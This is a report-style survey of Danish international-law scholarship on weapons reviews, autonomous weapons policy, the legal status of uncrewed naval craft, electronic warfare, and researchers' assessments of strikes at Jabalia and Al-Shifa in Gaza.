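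States can also share the work of review with each other. In April 2024 the Australian Defence Force gathered experts from eight states, including Norway, to discuss reviews of autonomous weapons, according to a meeting report quoted in barnoldlaw's *Weapons* (2024). An ally's results are most useful when both forces intend to use the weapon in similar surroundings. If Australia had tested a munition in the desert, for example, Denmark would still need to test it in a harbour before using it there.

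Cooperation would also bring some outside scrutiny, which Article 36 does not provide. A government reviews its own weapons, even ones it badly wants, and need not publish the results. In a memo on the report, Yde wrote that few states had systematic procedures and even fewer had published details of them. Denmark does better, since its circular is public and FMI's more detailed instructions are unclassified. Anyone can find out how Denmark is supposed to review a weapon, but not how it reviewed a particular one.

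### Danish policy since 2021

Trabucco (2023), in *Folkeretten og dødbringende autonome våbensystemer*, a memo based on a longer report, looked at the same problem from the buyer's side. Trabucco shared Yde's concerns about opaque and unpredictable systems and added a concern about bias, which can arise when the training data represent some people or objects badly. Trabucco wanted repeated rounds of testing to suit the way machine learning develops. Joint development projects seemed preferable to Trabucco over finished products because they give the buyer more control over design. They would also make buyers less dependent on suppliers' data, at least for states with the money and expertise to take part.

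Trabucco thought courts were unlikely to hold operators or companies criminally liable for what a machine did, but saw some risk for officials who acquire unreliable weapons. If that risk is real, those officials have a personal reason to want a thorough review.

Trabucco's first recommendation was that Denmark adopt a policy on autonomous weapons. The United States, Australia and France had announced development programmes, and Germany had publicly opposed the weapons, but Denmark had been "largely silent", according to Center for Militære Studier's *International Humanitarian Law and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023). Two years later, Jacobsen found that Denmark still had no policy or legal framework for responsible military AI. The defence ministry was working on its first strategy.

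Jacobsen, an adviser at Denmark's National Defence Technology Centre who thanked Yde for many discussions, also wanted a strong testing regime, and thought Denmark could lead a Nordic project on it with help from the software companies Terma and Systematic. But Jacobsen worried more than Yde about delays, and wanted lighter purchasing rules and more experiments in military units. For administrative software, where Jacobsen would begin, this hardly conflicts with Yde's advice, but it might for weapons, because a separate review procedure takes time.

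They differ more over where to test. Jacobsen regarded the war in Ukraine as the best available test of military AI, since the surroundings are real and the Ukrainian government accepts more risk. Denmark could pay for joint projects there and later adapt the products to NATO's standards. This would supply the realism that Yde asked for, but a review is meant to find serious errors before a weapon reaches a battlefield, where they can kill people. Using data from the war would be safer, because reviewers could run software on suitable data without firing anything. Graae (2026), in *Danmark får adgang til kampdata fra Ukraine til forsvarsindustrien*, reported in November that a new agreement will give the Danish forces access to Ukrainian combat data.

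In June 2026 the Danish armed forces announced an AI centre under the deputy chief of defence, with a laboratory to develop AI for all the services. The defence minister, Jeppe Bruus, said that investing in AI would strengthen the use of autonomous systems, according to B.T.'s *Forsvaret etablerer et nyt center for kunstig intelligens* (2026). The armed forces gave no further details when asked what the centre would do. Hahn-Nissen reported in *Nyt AI-center skal øge dansk kampkraft* (2026) that the centre had opened by September and that its aims included faster decisions.

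In October FMI ordered a command system from Systematic that uses AI to pick out possible drone threats, according to B.T.'s *Kunstig intelligens skal hjælpe Forsvaret med at opdage dronetrusler* (2026). The circular's definition of means of warfare includes equipment that can directly affect the forces' defensive capabilities, so FMI probably has to review this system too. Because review results are confidential, the public is unlikely to learn the outcome.

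Denmark does not appear to have published a policy on autonomous weapons or a revised review procedure since Yde's report. On 2 December 2026, Forsvarsoverblikket asked in *Danmarks Oprustning* where the overall plan was behind the country's purchases of drones and long-range weapons.

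## Uncrewed vessels, electronic warfare and legal comment on current wars

In 2025 the Danish armed forces arranged a trial of four uncrewed boats, powered by wind and sun, from the American company Saildrone, according to Maritime Danmark's *Forsvaret vil teste maritime droner*. The boats were meant to watch areas where the forces have little presence. The Atlantic Council describes them as fully autonomous sailboats for the Baltic and North Seas.

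Yde had examined the law on such craft in January 2023, in a background paper on uncrewed maritime systems, which are surface or underwater craft that operate without a captain or crew on board. They appeal to countries like Denmark, which must protect security and economic interests across vast sea areas. The University of Copenhagen's *Background paper on the legal framework* describes that work as expensive, slow and beyond the capacity of many traditional navies. But Yde considered the craft's legal status unsettled, because states disagree on whether they can be ships or warships. The craft's rights of navigation, immunity from other states and right to take part in hostilities depend on the answer.

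### Can a craft with nobody aboard be a warship?

Article 29 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, bears that state's marks, has a commissioned officer in command and is "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline".

The convention never defines "ship". In *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems*, Schmitt and Goddard (2017) thought the convention seemed to assume that ships have people on board, because it requires every ship to have a master and officers with suitable qualifications. But they thought it was too early for a firm conclusion. Some pollution treaties define ships far more broadly, because an oil spill does the same damage whoever causes it. *From technology to law*, an article about sea drones and the war in Ukraine, accepts that an uncrewed craft can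 be a ship, because none of the treaty definitions it examines requires anyone aboard.

The crew requirement is harder for uncrewed vessels to meet. Schmitt and Goddard concluded that uncrewed craft could not be warships on a plain reading of the text, though the criteria might become less strict over time. *From technology to law* reaches the same conclusion on different grounds. It argues that an officer can command from a distance, because commanding means giving orders, but that a crew has to be physically present. The article traces this requirement to the ban on privateers (private ships that governments licensed to plunder) and the need to distinguish them from a state's warships.

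That history supports the opposite conclusion at least as well. A naval officer controlling a vessel from ashore is under the same military discipline as one on a ship's bridge, and nobody would mistake either for a privateer. The US Navy's handbook says that neither the commander nor the crew need be on board, and Opinio Juris' *Rescue at Sea in Armed Conflict* (2025) reports growing acceptance of remote crews and commanders. The word "manned" is still the best argument against allowing crews and commanders to work remotely.

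A craft that makes its own decisions has a weaker claim to warship status, because software cannot hold an officer's commission. The Strategist's *How should the law treat underwater maritime autonomous vehicles?* likewise finds that status arguable for a remotely controlled craft but problematic for a fully autonomous one.

### A patrol craft seized by another state

Suppose a naval officer is steering an unarmed Danish patrol craft from shore when another state's coastguard lifts it out of the water and takes it to port. Something similar happened in December 2016, when Chinese forces seized an American underwater drone 50 nautical miles off the Philippines. The United States called it a "sovereign immune vessel" and demanded it back. China returned it about five days later, but that did not settle whether the drone had this legal status.

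If the coastguard seized the Danish craft on the high seas, Denmark would have a strong case as long as the craft was a ship, even if it was not a warship. Schmitt and Goddard point out that other government ships on non-commercial service have practically the same immunity as warships, so no foreign state may board or seize them. Ships other than warships may even seize pirate ships, if a government has marked and authorised them for the purpose.

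If the craft was not a ship, Denmark could still argue that it was state property. Schmitt and Goddard consider the immunity of state property well established but poorly understood, and think it would probably protect such a craft. The German navy's manual has a narrower rule that makes an uncrewed craft immune if an immune ship controls it. That rule would not help Denmark, because its officer is ashore.

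Denmark's position would be worse in the other state's territorial sea. A ship has a right of innocent passage there, but it must keep moving and may not collect information to the coastal state's detriment. A patrol craft with its cameras and sensors running might easily break that rule. The coastal state could then require a warship to leave. The Strategist notes that the coastal state may take "necessary steps" against other ships, though Schmitt and Goddard doubt that the immunity of government ships allows much more. If the craft is not a ship, it has no right of passage, and its mere presence might violate the coastal state's sovereignty.

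The craft's status could also affect what happened if the coastguard fired on it. An attack on a warship may count as an armed attack, which entitles the flag state to defend itself by force. According to *From technology to law*, an attack on a drone classed as a weapon would not in itself count as one, although it might still be an unlawful use of force. A government that insists that its drones are warships therefore gains protection for them, but may also make the loss of one a more serious crisis.

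In a war between the two states, immunity would no longer protect the craft, and the enemy could seize or sink it. Warship status would affect what the craft itself could do, because only warships have belligerent rights, which include attacking the enemy, stopping and searching merchant ships, and enforcing a blockade. But a crewed warship may use a drone as part of its equipment. In Schmitt and Goddard's example, drones watch for ships trying to break a blockade while the warship enforces it. The warship must keep actual control of the drones, and it may not launch them during innocent passage, when launching any military device is forbidden.

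For a navy that mainly wants to watch its waters in peacetime, whether a drone is a ship therefore matters much more than whether it is a warship. The Danish navy needs no right of passage in Denmark's own territorial sea.

### Sea drones in the war in Ukraine

*Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare* (2025), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, identified 60 programmes in 17 countries to develop uncrewed maritime systems. Almost half of the systems it reviewed can carry weapons, and incidents involving uncrewed craft have increased notably since 2023.

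The best-known examples are Ukraine's sea drones, which reportedly damaged a Russian frigate and a minesweeper at Sevastopol in October 2022. In 2024 Ukrainian Magura V5 drones reportedly sank several Russian vessels, and in 2025 media reported that Maguras had shot down a helicopter and a fighter jet. Ukraine usually calls these craft drones or weapons, and there is no public evidence that it has registered them as ships.

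*From technology to law* classifies uncrewed armed craft like these as weapons. *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare, Second Edition*, a restatement of the law from the US Naval War College, agrees about the expendable, explosive-laden boats that both sides have used, but accepts that other uncrewed vessels can be warships. *From technology to law* objects that Article 29 makes no exception for expendable craft, and that states could classify their drones however they liked if features such as expendability counted.

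The objection is fair as a reading of the treaty, but the manual's distinction makes practical sense. A boat that blows itself up against a target is more like a torpedo than a frigate, though a drone that shoots at a helicopter and can sail home is harder to classify.

This dispute hardly affects whether Ukraine may attack Russian warships, since a state at war may use weapons against them in any case. It matters more for precautions. If the drones are weapons, a state bound by Article 36 must review them before use. *From technology to law* also proposes new rules modelled on a 1907 convention. That convention requires a torpedo to become harmless after missing its target, and a drifting contact mine to become harmless within an hour after those who laid it lose control of it. Under the proposed rules, a remotely operated drone would have to disable itself within an hour after its operator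 loses control of it.

### Jamming and diverted weapons

An enemy can make an operator lose a drone by jamming its radio link. *The Legality of Electromagnetic Interference with Maritime Autonomous Vehicles* (Reynolds and Nasu, 2025) deals with that problem at sea. Yde and Ulrik Graff had examined electronic warfare more generally in August 2023, in *Elektronisk krigsførelse i folkeretligt perspektiv*. They found almost nothing on the subject in legal scholarship or in military manuals, including Denmark's.

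Jamming drowns out a signal with a stronger one. Spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver takes for a real one, which can make a ship's navigation system show the wrong position. Neither normally counts as an "attack" in the law of armed conflict, because an attack is an act of violence that causes death, injury or physical damage. Graff and Yde thought spoofing would probably be an attack if it foreseeably ran a ship aground, but most ships have backup systems that would prevent this. Some states and experts want a broader definition that would include temporary effects, mainly because of cyber operations. Denmark had not joined them, so Graff and Yde used the narrow definition.

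The definition matters because proportionality and most precautions apply only to attacks. Distinction applies more widely, to "military operations", which the first Additional Protocol does not define. Graff and Yde suggested that the term covers only activities closely connected with fighting. Jamming enemy radar before an air raid is clearly covered, but it easily complies with distinction because the radar is a military target. Blocking all civilian telephones in an area so that nobody can warn the enemy of an army's movements is a harder case, because the jamming is aimed directly at civilians. Jamming the signals around a patrol to stop the enemy from setting off roadside bombs is easier to defend, even if nearby telephones also stop working.

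The hardest problem arises when jamming or spoofing sends a weapon off course. Suppose an air force drops a satellite-guided bomb on an ammunition depot, the defenders spoof its guidance, and it hits a block of flats. The air force acted in good faith and had no reason to suspect the interference. The defenders were entitled to interfere with an enemy weapon, and if doing so did not count as an attack, they did not have to consider the civilians in the flats. Neither side has clearly broken the law. Graff and Yde called the question of responsibility extremely complex and left it open.

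They saw a partial answer in the defenders' duty to protect civilians under their own control from the effects of attacks. The negotiators probably weren't thinking of electronic warfare when they drafted that rule, but the rule might bar the riskiest kinds of jamming and spoofing in crowded areas. What the defenders can foresee may also help answer the question. Defenders who shift a bomb's course by a known distance have, in effect, chosen where it lands, while those who only block its signal may have no idea where it will land.

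In *Targeting a Satellite*, Simonen warns that interference with satellite signals often affects civilians in third countries and creates growing risks for aviation. Graff and Yde argued for more legal work partly on practical grounds. Armed forces often refrain from using equipment whose legality is in doubt, so the Danish forces would themselves benefit from clearer rules.

### When researchers may speak of a war crime

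On 24 November 2023, Schack and colleagues, including Yde, opened an update on the war between Israel and Hamas by explaining when they thought researchers could judge particular attacks while the fighting continued and the facts were incomplete. The question was politically sensitive in Denmark, where people were debating how the government should act towards Israel, and Yde and his co-authors wanted to protect their standing as independent experts.

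Only courts can convict people or order states to pay compensation. But the authors held that researchers may assess whether a known attack meets the legal definition of a crime, provided they explain their method, present their sources and state their doubts. They acknowledged that treaties are often vague and relevant judgments few, but did not think this made every case impossible to assess.

They gave the example of Bucha, near Kyiv, where photographs showed dead people in civilian clothes with their hands tied behind their backs. An earlier InterMil update had said only that the material "strongly suggested" Russian war crimes. The pictures alone could not rule out, for instance, that someone had tied the hands after death.

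### Jabalia and Al-Shifa

On 31 October 2023 Israel bombed the Jabalia refugee camp in Gaza. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a disproportionate attack is a war crime if the attacker knows that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. Schack and colleagues thought they could apply this test to the bombing because they had credible information on both the harm and the advantage.

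- **Military advantage.** The Israeli military said within hours that its main target was Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander. It added that the strike was part of a wider attack on Hamas infrastructure, had damaged the group's command and control in the area, and had killed a larger number of other fighters.
- **Civilian harm.** Weapons experts thought Israel had probably used several guided bombs of just under a tonne each. They fell on an exceptionally crowded area where many civilians had stayed despite Israeli warnings. Airwars, an organisation that counts civilian casualties, estimated at least 126 civilians dead and 280 injured.

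The authors inferred that Israel must have known that a great many civilians were present. To judge whether the expected harm was excessive, they used two cases from the Yugoslavia tribunal. In one, judges had found attacks on a senior military and political leader disproportionate because they put many civilians at risk in residential areas. The accused were acquitted on appeal, so the finding formally lapsed, although the reasons for the acquittal had little to do with proportionality. The other was the case of the soldiers in a mixed crowd, in which the judges' remarks on proportionality were not decisive.

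From this, Schack and colleagues provisionally concluded that it seemed reasonable to regard the Jabalia strike as a war crime. Their inference about what Israel knew is stronger than their weighing of civilian harm against military advantage, because neither precedent is firm and they had no figure for the other fighters killed, whose deaths would add to the advantage. The casualty count is also only indirect evidence, since the crime depends on what the attacker expected before the strike.

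They were more reserved about the fighting in and around Al-Shifa hospital. Hospitals have special protection, which they can lose if someone uses them for acts harmful to the enemy. Treating wounded fighters is not such an act. Healthy fighters who use the building as a base may end its protection, but the attacker must first give a proper warning and a chance to evacuate. If there is doubt, the hospital stays protected.

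Israel had published material intended to show that Hamas used tunnels under Al-Shifa hospital, including to hold hostages. If so, the authors wrote, Hamas had committed an obvious war crime and the Israeli attacks might be lawful, though each would still have to meet the especially strict proportionality requirements for hospitals. They did not have enough detail to go further. Unlike the single strike at Jabalia, where the attacker had named its own target, Al-Shifa involved several attacks that each needed a separate assessment, and the central fact was still one side's allegation.

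The update also considered what Israeli war crimes would mean for Denmark. When a state seriously breaches the most fundamental rules of international law, other states must not recognise the resulting situation as lawful or help to maintain it. The basic rules of the law of armed conflict are widely accepted to be among those fundamental rules. But the update found it very uncertain what this duty requires in practice, and whether it varies with a state's ties to the offending state.
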